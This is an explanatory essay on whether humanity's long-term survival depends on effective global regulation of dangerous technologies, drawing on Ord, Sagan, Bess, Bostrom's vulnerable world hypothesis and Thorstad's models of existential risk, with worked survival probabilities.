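# Does a long human future depend on effective global regulation?

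## What the claim says and where it comes from

Since 1945 a number of scientists, philosophers and historians have argued that humanity can have a long future only if it controls its most dangerous technologies worldwide. Nuclear weapons were the first of these, followed by engineered pathogens, advanced artificial intelligence and the mass burning of fossil fuels. They argue that no country can contain such dangers alone, because the damage crosses borders and a country that holds back leaves its rivals free to go ahead. That future could be very long. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book *The Precipice* that a typical species lasts about a million years. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least 500 million more.

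### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) divides such catastrophes into three kinds: a world without people, a world whose civilization has collapsed beyond recovery, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives in a terrible form that people can no longer change. The last is a case of what writers on the subject call lock-in, in which a set of values or institutions becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. Because the loss of potential must be permanent, even a disaster that kills a large share of humanity may not qualify. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people of Europe and perhaps one in ten worldwide, but Ord told the Future of Life Institute that it posed no real existential risk, since civilization did not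 collapse.

Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe in a stated period, such as a century. Ord puts the risk from natural causes below about one in a thousand per century, based on humanity's survival through some 2,000 centuries. In *The Precipice* he puts the risk from all causes over the next hundred years at one in six, a personal judgement with no comparable record to support it.

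The gap between those two figures is the idea behind the time of perils, a limited period of high existential risk, after which the risk falls to a low level if humanity survives. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, find two claims in this idea. Few writers dispute the first, that the risk is higher now than ever before. The second is that the risk will later fall drastically and for good, and it is controversial whether the remaining risk, called the post-peril risk, will be low. They cite the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that hardly anyone has defended this second claim beyond pointing to some vague mechanism such as growing wisdom. Jebari and Adler propose global regulation as a candidate mechanism. However, they consider only extinction, which leaves out the possibility that humanity survives under a world government that locks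 in a tyranny, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

### From the atomic bomb to *Planet in Peril*

Plans for a universal government are far older than nuclear weapons. Dante wanted a universal monarchy, while Kant, in 1795, preferred a league of free republics because he expected a world government to become a tyranny. Nuclear weapons added a new argument for such plans, that survival depended on them. Bertrand Russell wrote within weeks of Hiroshima that only an international government with a monopoly of serious weapons could permanently prevent great wars, and Albert Einstein campaigned for a world government in the following years. Some theorists of power politics agreed. James Burnham, as Jebari and Adler recount, argued in 1947 that nuclear weapons would undoubtedly lead either to the destruction of civilization or to a world empire with an absolute monopoly over them.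 This school reasoned that once even a small state can destroy a large one, every state has more to gain from submitting to a common power.

Nearly eighty years later, there has been neither a nuclear holocaust nor a world empire. That is evidence against any short deadline, but it does not show that the danger was slight. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered his crew to fire a nuclear torpedo at the American ships above, and the flotilla's commander, who happened to be on board, talked him out of it. Even at a yearly risk of one in two hundred, the chance of getting through eighty years is about two in three, so surviving that long is only weak evidence that the risk was negligible.

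In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) extended the argument beyond Earth. He imagined a progression that might occur on many planets. Life forms, intelligence emerges, intelligent beings discover science, and "in a flash" they have inventions that can alter their world. Some civilizations then "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and pass safely through the time of perils, while others perish. This is conjecture, since nobody has observed another civilization. Sagan had better evidence from Earth, where people have been slow to recognize the dangers of their inventions. CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators, date from the 1920s and 1930s, but scientists discovered only in 1974 that they attack the ozone layer. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but nobody understood the global consequences of a thermonuclear war until 1983. Given such delays, and the range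 of technologies under development, Sagan thought it likely that other dangers of our own making remain undiscovered.

Sagan's sentence doesn't specify who sets the limits, so a treaty, a custom or a world state would all fit it. He also thought that limits were not enough. Because impacts from space will eventually endanger every planet, he argued, every surviving civilization must also learn to travel and settle beyond its own. He thought humanity would need changes in government, industry and ethics, and admitted that "it may be too difficult for us", but added that people had often made lasting social changes that nearly everyone thought impossible.

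Ord adopted Sagan's picture of a species whose power has outgrown its wisdom, and in *The Precipice* he built a three-phase strategy on it. Humanity first reaches existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low, by escaping present dangers and building safeguards that will hold against later ones. In the second phase, the "long reflection", people work out what kind of future would be best. Humanity sets about achieving its potential only in the third. The order makes sense because humanity can postpone a choice about the far future but cannot reverse an existential catastrophe.

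Regulation becomes relevant in the first phase. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that if one country holds off developing something, others might go ahead and produce a similar amount of risk. He favors wiser collective decisions, and gives institutions that overcome this problem between states as an example. He does not recommend a campaign to slow technology down, because he expects it would fail and annoy people. Ord (2022) was firmer in *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?*, an essay for the United Nations' Human Development Report: "A large part of the answer has to come from international institutions." (The blog post *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war* reprints the passage.) That leaves part of the answer to come from elsewhere, and coordination between states falls well short of a world government.

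The historian Michael Bess goes further in *Planet in Peril* (2022). Drawing on fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence and synthetic biology (the making of new life forms), he argues that dangers to the whole planet need instruments that work on the same scale. Each technology brings great power, so nations race to have it first and set caution aside, thinking that someone else will build it anyway. Sound technical solutions then fail for political reasons. His example is Ronald Reagan's missile shield of 1983, which he thinks failed because Reagan did not embed it in a new international system beyond the rivalry of the Cold War. The example is open to doubt, since the technical obstacles alone could have stopped the shield, but the general point about racing does not depend on it.

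Bess proposes a federal system that would grow step by step out of the United Nations and mature by about 2150, a date he calls speculative. National governments would keep most everyday business. The UN and its agencies would coordinate military security, climate policy and the regulation of dangerous technologies, with weighted voting, economic sanctions and a collective military force to deal with "rogues, cheaters, or fanatics". He judges that earlier efforts, including the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic weapons, fell far short. He answers the charge of utopianism by pointing to Western Europe, which in 1950 had just come out of centuries of rivalry and war and four decades later was signing the Maastricht Treaty. This precedent shows that old enemies can bind themselves to one another, but it is weaker as a model for the planet because the states that signed at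 Maastricht were all democracies and none of them was a rival superpower. Bess himself lists creating a political system in which dictatorships and democracies can work together as one of the key challenges.

### What "effective global regulation" can mean

Effective global regulation is any worldwide arrangement that reliably stops catastrophic uses of technology, including uses by those who refuse to cooperate. Very different arrangements could fit this definition.

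The lightest form of global regulation is a set of specialized treaties that each forbid or limit one thing, as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does. A treaty binds the states that join it and mostly relies on them to enforce it at home. An international agency with powers of inspection and enforcement can look for violations and penalize them. In a federation such as the one Bess describes, member states hand a few subjects to a common authority and keep the rest. A world state has a monopoly on legitimate organized violence everywhere. The political scientist Alexander Wendt, whose theory Jebari and Adler discuss, thinks a world state is inevitable and guesses that it will take about 200 years.

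The singleton is the most abstract of these notions. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that spreads to everyone because its followers favour one another and put outsiders at a disadvantage. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

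A global institution can be strong without being centralized. As Jebari and Adler describe his view, Daniel Deudney proposes a republican and federal institution that would put weapons of mass destruction under control systems requiring several separate authorities to agree. Every state would depend on the institution for security, and no single body would hold the weapons. Deudney intends it to end the anarchy between states without creating a world state.

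How believable the claim is depends on which of these arrangements it refers to. Few people would deny that a long future needs at least some treaties on dangerous technologies. Few would believe that treaties alone secure it, since they do little about states that never signed or groups that hide. A singleton, an agency that can put down every challenge, could presumably close a forbidden laboratory, but it is a bold claim that nothing weaker would be enough. An advocate who shows that humanity needs treaties has not yet shown that it needs a world state.

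Jebari and Adler think the differences matter little for extinction risk. They require only that a "world system of governance" make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority that states regard as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. A voluntary union could do this as well as a world state could. Their view is reasonable if the danger comes from great powers, and they hold that only a war between great powers, not a terrorist attack or a small war, is likely to bring a nuclear exchange large enough to threaten extinction. Bess gives reasons to doubt their view for newer technologies. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large industrial plants, and they leave a radioactive trace. Engineered microbes will be much easier to make and conceal, in many laboratories, and he quotes the biologist George Church on the danger of "biohackers" who work alone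 and in secret. A union of peaceful states might do nothing to stop such a person. Whether an arrangement is effective therefore depends on who can do the damage, and that may change as the technology does.

### The argument and three ways to read it

Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. Technologies that could cause an existential catastrophe will keep arriving.
2. Without effective global regulation, every period carries a risk of existential catastrophe that does not shrink towards zero.
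3. Only effective global regulation can bring that risk down to a very low level and keep it there.
4. Therefore a long future for humanity requires effective global regulation.

The conclusion also depends on the mathematical fact that if the risk of catastrophe never shrinks towards zero, catastrophe is practically certain eventually, even if the risk in any one century is modest.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis supports the forecast that dangerous technologies will keep arriving. It holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless governance becomes much stronger. But Bess, who wants strong governance, warns against treating inventions as inevitable. Writers in the 1950s expected hypersonic passenger flight by the year 2000. Supersonic airliners did fly, but they were too expensive for airlines, and today's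 airliners are no faster than those of the 1960s. This example shows that societies leave some feasible machines unbuilt or unused. It is less reassuring about weapons, because cost has seldom deterred rivals from building them.

But the argument depends mostly on the word "only". The third step makes two claims, that regulation can do the job and that nothing else can, and the conclusion uses just the second. If regulation could not do the job either, it would still be trivially true that a long future requires regulation, because no long future would be possible.

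People who say that humanity's future depends on global regulation may therefore mean any of three things. The first is that regulation is necessary for a long future. Burnham's choice between ruin and empire has this form, and so does the conclusion of the numbered argument. One other dependable way to keep risk low would refute this claim, and the usual candidates are defensive technology and self-sufficient settlements in space.

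Or they may mean that regulation is sufficient, so that humanity will have a long future once it has effective regulation. Sagan comes close to this when he writes that some civilizations set limits and come through safely, but he adds that they also need spaceflight. Part of the sufficiency claim is true by definition, since regulation that failed to stop catastrophic uses of technology would not be effective. It is an open question whether any real institution could meet that definition for thousands of years. The definition also leaves out some dangers, such as an asteroid or the regulator itself.

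On the modest reading, which Jebari and Adler defend, regulation lowers existential risk, perhaps by a great deal, alongside other measures. They expect world governance to reduce most of the known extinction risks, though not to zero, and to give civilization the chance to reduce them in other ways. Bess moves between this reading and the stronger one, that regulation is necessary. He makes the stronger claim when he writes that an effective response to the four dangers "will require" moving beyond a system in which each nation fends for itself. But he also writes that the benefits of cooperation grow by degrees, and that sensible precautions could improve humanity's chances even if the institutions of 2150 are no better than today's. If regulation merely helps, every partial institution is worth having for the risk it removes. If full regulation is necessary, partial institutions can still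 give humanity more time, but that time is worth little unless somebody uses it to complete them.

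## How low the risk must stay for a long future

A risk that never shrinks towards zero makes an existential catastrophe practically certain eventually, though it could take five centuries or five million, depending on the size of the risk. A risk that seems tolerable over a human lifetime can make catastrophe likely over the lifespan of a species.

### Survival under a constant risk

Suppose humanity faces the same existential risk, r, in every century. It survives n centuries with probability (1 − r)^n. Adding up these probabilities for every n from 1 upward gives the expected number of further centuries humanity completes, (1 − r)/r.

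Ord's one in six is an estimate for the next hundred years only, and he does not predict that the risk will stay that high. If it did, humanity would last an average of (5/6)/(1/6) = 5 more centuries. It would be more likely than not to end within four centuries, and would have a 16% chance of lasting another thousand years. The table shows how these prospects change as the risk falls.

| Risk per century | Expected further centuries | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
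|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 5 | 1 in 80 million | practically nil |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 37% | practically nil |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 90% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | 99.9% | 90% |

For humanity to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, about as long as a typical species, the yearly risk, a, must satisfy (1 − a)^1,000,000 = 0.9. That gives a risk of about one in ten million per year, or one in 95,000 per century, about 16,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century.

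The risk that the 90% target allows is also lower than the risk from nature. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) reports Ord's estimate that the natural risk in the next century is one in ten thousand. If that risk held in every century, humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years, even if its own technology posed no danger. Perfect regulation of technology would therefore fall short of the target unless people also learned to deflect asteroids or survive their impact.

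Long spans of time also make it easy to mistake an enormous improvement for a tiny one. In 2013 Bostrom imagined an Earth that supports a billion people for another billion years, or about 10^16 future lives, and concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that this calculation works only for cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at some time in the whole billion years. Even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving those ten million centuries requires the risk in each century to be no more than about 1.6 in a million by Thorstad's figure, though his formula yields 1.8. The seemingly tiny reduction would therefore mean cutting the risk per century about a hundred thousandfold from the levels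 that many writers assume today.

### Estimates of the present risk

Those levels come from a few published guesses. *High risk, low reward* cites two others alongside Ord's one in six. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that civilization had a 50% chance of collapsing by 2100, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by the same date. The three figures measure different things, since a collapsed civilization may recover and Ord's figure covers permanent tyranny as well as extinction. The conference participants are also likely to worry about catastrophic risk more than most people do.

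The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a more careful exercise, shows how little agreement there is. It brought together 170 people, half of them superforecasters (generalists with a good record in short-term forecasting contests) and half experts in the relevant fields. They answered 59 questions, argued in groups and revised their answers. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) used their forecasts to estimate the dangers of engineered pathogens. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that such a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median expert gave 10.25%.

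The two groups were much further apart on extinction. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk from these new biological dangers 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. If the risk is constant, that is roughly the difference between a future of a thousand years and one of 140,000. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters and regards the tournament as the best source available. But the organizers could reward accuracy only on questions about 2024 and 2030, and on other questions had to reward people for predicting one another's answers. A good record on short-term questions is only a weak reason to trust a forecaster about 2100.

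If the superforecasters are right about biological dangers and the other dangers are similarly small, humanity may have much more time than Ord thinks. The risk would still have to stay very low for humanity to last a million years.

### When the risk falls

The risk need not stay constant. If it varies, humanity's chance of lasting indefinitely is the product of its chances of surviving each century. That product stays above zero as long as no century's risk is 100% and the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total.

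Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe is one in six this century and halves every century after that. The risks add up to 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/24 and so on, or 1/3. Multiplying the chances of surviving each century, 5/6 × 11/12 × 23/24 and so on, gives humanity about a 70% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. About four fifths of the remaining 30% risk would fall in the first two centuries.

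How quickly the risk falls matters a great deal. If it halved only once every ten centuries, the chance of lasting indefinitely would drop from 70% to about 3%. Even if the risk shrank towards zero, catastrophe would eventually be certain if it fell too slowly. For example, if the risks in successive centuries were 1/6, 1/12, 1/18, 1/24 and so on, their sum would grow without limit, and humanity would have a 19% chance of reaching a million years before the catastrophe. So an advocate of regulation has to show that the risk would fall fast enough.

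Humanity could still have a very long future if the risk eventually stopped falling. Fourteen halvings would take it from one in six to about one in 100,000. If it stayed there, humanity would have a 90% chance of lasting another million years.

### Thorstad's Simple Model

Writers on existential risk often assume that the higher the risk is, the more good people can do by reducing it. Thorstad uses a set of models to argue that the opposite is closer to the truth. The simplest goes back to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, whose work Thorstad had already extended in a working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). It assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, that every century carries the same risk, r, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, after which nothing of value happens. The expected value of the world is then

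V = v(1 − r)/r,

which is the expected number of further centuries multiplied by the value of each.

Suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. The value of the world rises by fv, whatever r is. At a risk of 20% per century, the world is worth 4v. If people halve this century's risk, they have a 90% chance of completing a century worth v, with a future worth another 4v after it. The world is then worth 0.9 × 5v = 4.5v, a gain of 0.5v. At a risk of 2%, the world is worth 49v, and halving this century's risk raises that to 0.99 × 50v = 49.5v, the same gain. When the risk is lower, people have a longer expected future to protect, but halving the risk removes less danger, and the two effects cancel exactly.

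So on this model nobody can gain more than one century's worth of value by making the present century safe, because the same danger returns in the next. Thorstad tries several changes to the assumptions:

- If people cut the risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fraction, the gain is fv/r, so a cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times as much at a risk of 0.2% as at 20%.
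- If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v at a risk of 20% and 500v at a risk of 0.02%. If it grows with the square of that number, the figures are 4.5v and about five million v.
- If people cut the risk by the fraction f in every future century, the gain is fv/((1 − f)r). At a starting risk of 20%, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth five ninths of a century, and a permanent cut of nine tenths is worth 45 centuries.

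The last result matters for global regulation, which is meant to outlast its founders. A regulator that permanently removed nine tenths of a 20% risk per century would do immense good, but it would leave humanity with an expected future of 49 centuries, roughly the time since the first Egyptian pyramids. A flawless regulator that lasted N centuries would add only N centuries to the expected future if the old risk then returned, as *High risk, low reward* shows.

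A treaty on a single technology has the same problem, because the other risks remain. If such a treaty permanently cut a one-in-six risk by a fifth, the expected future would grow from 5 centuries to 6.5. Thorstad calls ignoring these other risks a mistake about background risk, and he finds it in an influential estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of biosecurity. They considered a 250 billion dollar programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. One of their three methods put its cost at 18 to 50 dollars per year of life saved, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years. With a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between 7,100 and 20,000 dollars, because most of the people the programme was meant to save would never live.

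Partial measures still have value. A treaty also protects people alive now, and these models leave out most of that benefit. But the expected length of the future depends on the risk that remains, so the last reductions in risk add the most to it. Cutting the risk per century from one in six to one in sixty adds 54 centuries. Cutting it further to one in six hundred adds 540, even though the change in percentage points is much smaller.

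### The time-of-perils model

Thorstad thinks that a pessimist about present risk has one good way to restore the great value of reducing it, which is to suppose that the danger is temporary. In his model humanity faces a high risk, r, for N centuries and a much lower post-peril risk, q, in every century after that. It reaches safety with probability (1 − r)^N. The expected value of the world becomes

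V = v[1 − (1 − r)^N](1 − r)/r + v(1 − r)^N(1 − q)/q.

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and can never exceed v(1 − r)/r, the value of a world that stays dangerous forever. Most of the expected value comes from the second term, which multiplies the chance of reaching safety by the value of the safe world. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, humanity has a 64% chance of reaching safety and an expected future of about 641 centuries. If the danger lasts 20 centuries instead, the chance of reaching safety falls to about 1.2% and the expected future to 15 or 16 centuries.

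Cutting the present century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1)S,

where S = v(1 − q)/q is the value of the safe world. *High risk, low reward* tabulates this gain for a cut of a tenth in a 20% risk, with the results in multiples of v.

| Post-peril risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
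| 0.1% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160.0 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

With two perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, the first term is 0.1 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.036. The safe world is worth 0.999/0.001 = 999 centuries, so the second term is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999 = 15.98, and the total is 16.0 centuries. The table in the paper's penultimate draft is correct, but the text mistakenly gives 160 centuries for this case, which is the value for a post-peril risk of 0.01%.

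The table shows why both conditions matter. If the post-peril risk is 1%, even a short time of perils leaves the gain below two centuries, because that risk is still too high for a very long future. If the perils last 50 centuries, the post-peril risk hardly matters, because humanity has only about one chance in 70,000 of surviving that long. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% daily chance of dying, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Each can expect a long and happy life if they survive. It makes sense for the first to spend a great deal on surviving, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might do better to enjoy the time left.

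The first condition limits how long global regulation can take to arrive. Bess imagines his federal system maturing by about 2150. If the risk stays at one in six per century until then, there is about a one in five chance that an existential catastrophe comes first. If humanity has to wait the 200 years that Wendt guesses for a world state, the chance is about 31%. Humanity would probably avoid a catastrophe during either wait, but over two thousand years the chance of one would rise to about 97%.

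The second condition is harder to meet. Ord's figure would have to fall by a factor of more than a thousand to reach the 0.01% row of the table. The experts' forecasts in the tournament are weak evidence of some decline. Their medians imply that the yearly chance of a devastating engineered pandemic beginning will fall sevenfold, from about 0.35% between 2030 and 2050 to about 0.05% in the following half-century. The superforecasters' medians show hardly any decline.

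Thorstad also doubts that pessimists' reasons for thinking the risk is high give them grounds to expect it to fall. They usually blame powerful new technology, and technology will probably become more powerful still, so anyone who expects the danger to pass has to explain what will end it. Thorstad considers growing wisdom, economic growth and space settlement as explanations and finds none of them convincing. His case against the time of perils is incomplete, however, because he sets aside the possibility that artificial intelligence will put civilization under a singleton, a single entity able to manage the risks.

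### Whether a small chance of safety is enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies that even a 1% chance that the time of perils is real would make the expected future long, because the futures in which risk becomes very low are so long that they dominate the average.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will fall to one in a million after two centuries. Humanity can expect 4 more centuries under the first hypothesis and about 640,000 under the second. The weighted average is about 6,400 centuries, and nearly all of it comes from the second hypothesis, which the person thinks is almost certainly false. It would be a mistake to average the two risks first, which gives 19.8% per century and a future of about four centuries, because that treats a small chance of lasting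 safety as a slight improvement in every century.

But the expected length of humanity's future can be large even when a long future is unlikely. In this example, humanity has only about a 0.64% chance of surviving the next ten thousand years. Yetter-Chappell's reply is a good reason to care about reducing existential risk, since a small chance of reaching safety may be very valuable, but it gives no reason to expect a long future.

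Thorstad calls this way of arguing the "nontrivial probability gambit" and answers it in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), a post on his blog. His first objection is that anyone can invent a hypothesis with enormous stakes. In one of his examples, everybody in the future must listen to Christmas carols forever. In another, a dictator named Carol tortures all living beings for a very long time. Nobody should give these ideas a 1% credence merely because they would matter so much if true. The sensible response is to ask how plausible they are, and he thinks the same question applies to the time of perils.

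Thorstad then lists what the hypothesis must include to yield the huge values. Existential risk must be high now, at perhaps 10 to 20% this century. It must then fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries and stay low without exception for a million years or more. He sees no obvious reason to give this combination a probability near 1%, or even near one in 100,000.

The risk must stay low without exception, so an institution that works nearly all the time would not be enough. If the world were perfectly safe for 99 centuries out of every hundred but returned to a one in six risk in the hundredth, a million years would contain a hundred of these lapses. Humanity would survive them all with a probability of about one in 80 million.

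Thorstad also objects to repeated use of the reply. Someone may appeal to a small probability to defend the time of perils, then defend a vast future population or a disputed moral theory the same way. If the argument needs all of these to be true, the small probabilities multiply and can offset even an astronomical value. Some decision theories would reject the argument sooner because they ignore very small probabilities. Thorstad mentions proposed thresholds from one in 100,000, which the Marquis de Condorcet recommended, to 5 in 10^16.

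Yetter-Chappell answered in the comments that he had already made an exception for cases in which an opposite hypothesis cancels the stakes. He also denied that Thorstad's low starting probability should be the default. People differ about what is implausible before any argument, and he finds some of Thorstad's assumptions extreme, such as Thorstad's confidence about what technology cannot do within a few centuries. He thinks Carl Shulman, another writer on existential risk, has made a reasonable case for lasting stability. According to the *Time of perils* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Shulman expects the rate of existential catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives, partly because wealth and technology will protect people from every natural disaster.

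In the example above, if the post-peril risk is one in a million, the hopeful hypothesis adds more to the expected future than the gloomy one as long as the credence in it is above about one in 160,000. If the post-peril risk is one in ten thousand, that threshold rises to about one in 1,600.

A probability below both thresholds seems too low. Unlike the endless carols, low existential risk has a precedent, because humanity lived with it for some 2,000 centuries before it had weapons that could end civilization. That history is a reason to take the possibility of low risk seriously, but only a weak reason to think that low risk will return while the weapons, or the knowledge of how to make them, remain.

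### What survival would be evidence for

If humanity lasts a very long time, people living then could use Bayes' rule to work out how likely it is that regulation saved them. They would multiply the initial probability of each hypothesis by the chance of survival if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

If effective global regulation has a starting probability of 10% and lowers the risk to 0.1% per century, while the risk without it is 10% per century, then a regulated world survives 100 centuries with probability 0.999^100, or about 0.905. An unregulated world survives that long with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.000027. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities of 10% and 90% gives 0.0905 and 0.000024, so if the world survives 100 centuries, the probability that it has effective regulation is over 99.9%.

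The evidence builds up slowly. After 10 centuries of survival, the probability of regulation has risen only from 10% to 24%, and after 20 it is still just under a half. Surviving the eighty years since Hiroshima would raise it to less than 11%. These probabilities are conditional on survival, and on the same assumptions humanity has only about a 9% chance of lasting the 100 centuries.

In the example, regulation is the only route to low risk. An advocate of regulation has to prove that, so the example supports the view that a long future requires regulation less strongly than it appears to.

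The risk could also be low for some reason other than regulation. Perhaps defence turns out to be easier than attack, or the feared weapons are much harder to build than people thought. We can give this hypothesis a starting probability of 20% and the same risk of 0.1% per century, keep regulation at 10%, and leave 70% for a world that stays dangerous. After 100 centuries of survival, the probability of the dangerous world is close to zero, the probability of regulation is about 33%, and the probability that something else kept the risk low is about 67%.

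Both hypotheses predict survival equally well, so the odds between them would stay at two to one even after ten thousand more centuries. If they implied different risks, survival would favour the one with the lower risk, but slowly. Surviving 100 centuries would favour a risk of 0.01% per century over a risk of 0.1% by a factor of only about 1.1.

Survival is therefore evidence that the risk was low, but it favours regulation as the explanation only over hypotheses that imply a high risk. To conclude that regulation kept the risk low, our descendants would need other evidence, such as records of dangerous projects that inspectors found and stopped, or signs that the danger rose whenever enforcement lapsed.

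## Why new technologies could keep bringing new threats

The case for global regulation begins with a forecast that people will keep inventing technologies that could cause an existential catastrophe. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the best-known argument for taking this forecast seriously. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial, and others are shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he sees little sign of careful policy.

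His main illustration is a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. He supposes instead that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading it, and without an explanation he could hardly have persuaded them to stop publishing. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess why, and some would have succeeded. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway.

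In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, paid informers and executed offenders on the spot after losing a few cities. In the pessimistic one, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons, and the knowledge of how to make them survives to threaten any later civilization that relearns how to make glass and electricity.

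This bomb is physically impossible, but nobody could have known that before doing the research. The natural scarcity of bomb material, which no policy brought about, has done much to limit nuclear weapons to nine states.

### What the hypothesis says

Put loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more precise version, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that will very probably lead to the devastation of civilization, unless the world has by then moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which he thinks describes the present world, has three features:

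- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
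- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The hypothesis is conditional, so it does not imply that civilization is doomed. Humanity could escape by leaving the semi-anarchic condition, which Bostrom proposes to do through much stronger policing and global governance. A vulnerability can also end without these measures if somebody invents an affordable protection, but if no protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

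He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. People who cite him as having shown that a black ball is coming overstate his claim.

Bostrom also uses "devastation" in a special sense, to mean any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Such an event would be worse than anything in modern history. Fifteen percent is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined, and world GDP fell by 15% or less in the Great Depression. Even the Black Death, counted worldwide, would fall short of the mortality threshold. But an event could pass either threshold and leave billions of people alive to rebuild. Bostrom chose these thresholds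 because he wants to know when the danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, and he thinks a catastrophe well short of extinction could be bad enough.

### Four types of vulnerability

The "easy nukes" world has what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. Their motives might be ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or a wish to see what would happen. Very few people would act on such motives, but in a large population somebody will. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter, though he offers no data for this. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide.

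A more destructive weapon could threaten civilization even if it were harder to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a disease able to kill billions, a single success would be enough, and he thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. Groups with such aims have existed, including Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

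A Type-2a vulnerability ("safe first strike") involves states or other powerful actors, whose motives can be ordinary. During the Cold War, each superpower came to believe that it could not destroy all the other's missile submarines, so a surprise attack would bring retaliation. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would survive more or less intact, and each would know that the other knew this too. Mutual fear could start a war that neither government wanted. The scenario has some basis in history. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a time when the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

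The harm in a Type-2a case may also be a risk rather than a certainty. For example, in a race to develop superintelligent machines, the leading developer might have to choose between releasing its system before it is safe and losing the lead to a more reckless rival.

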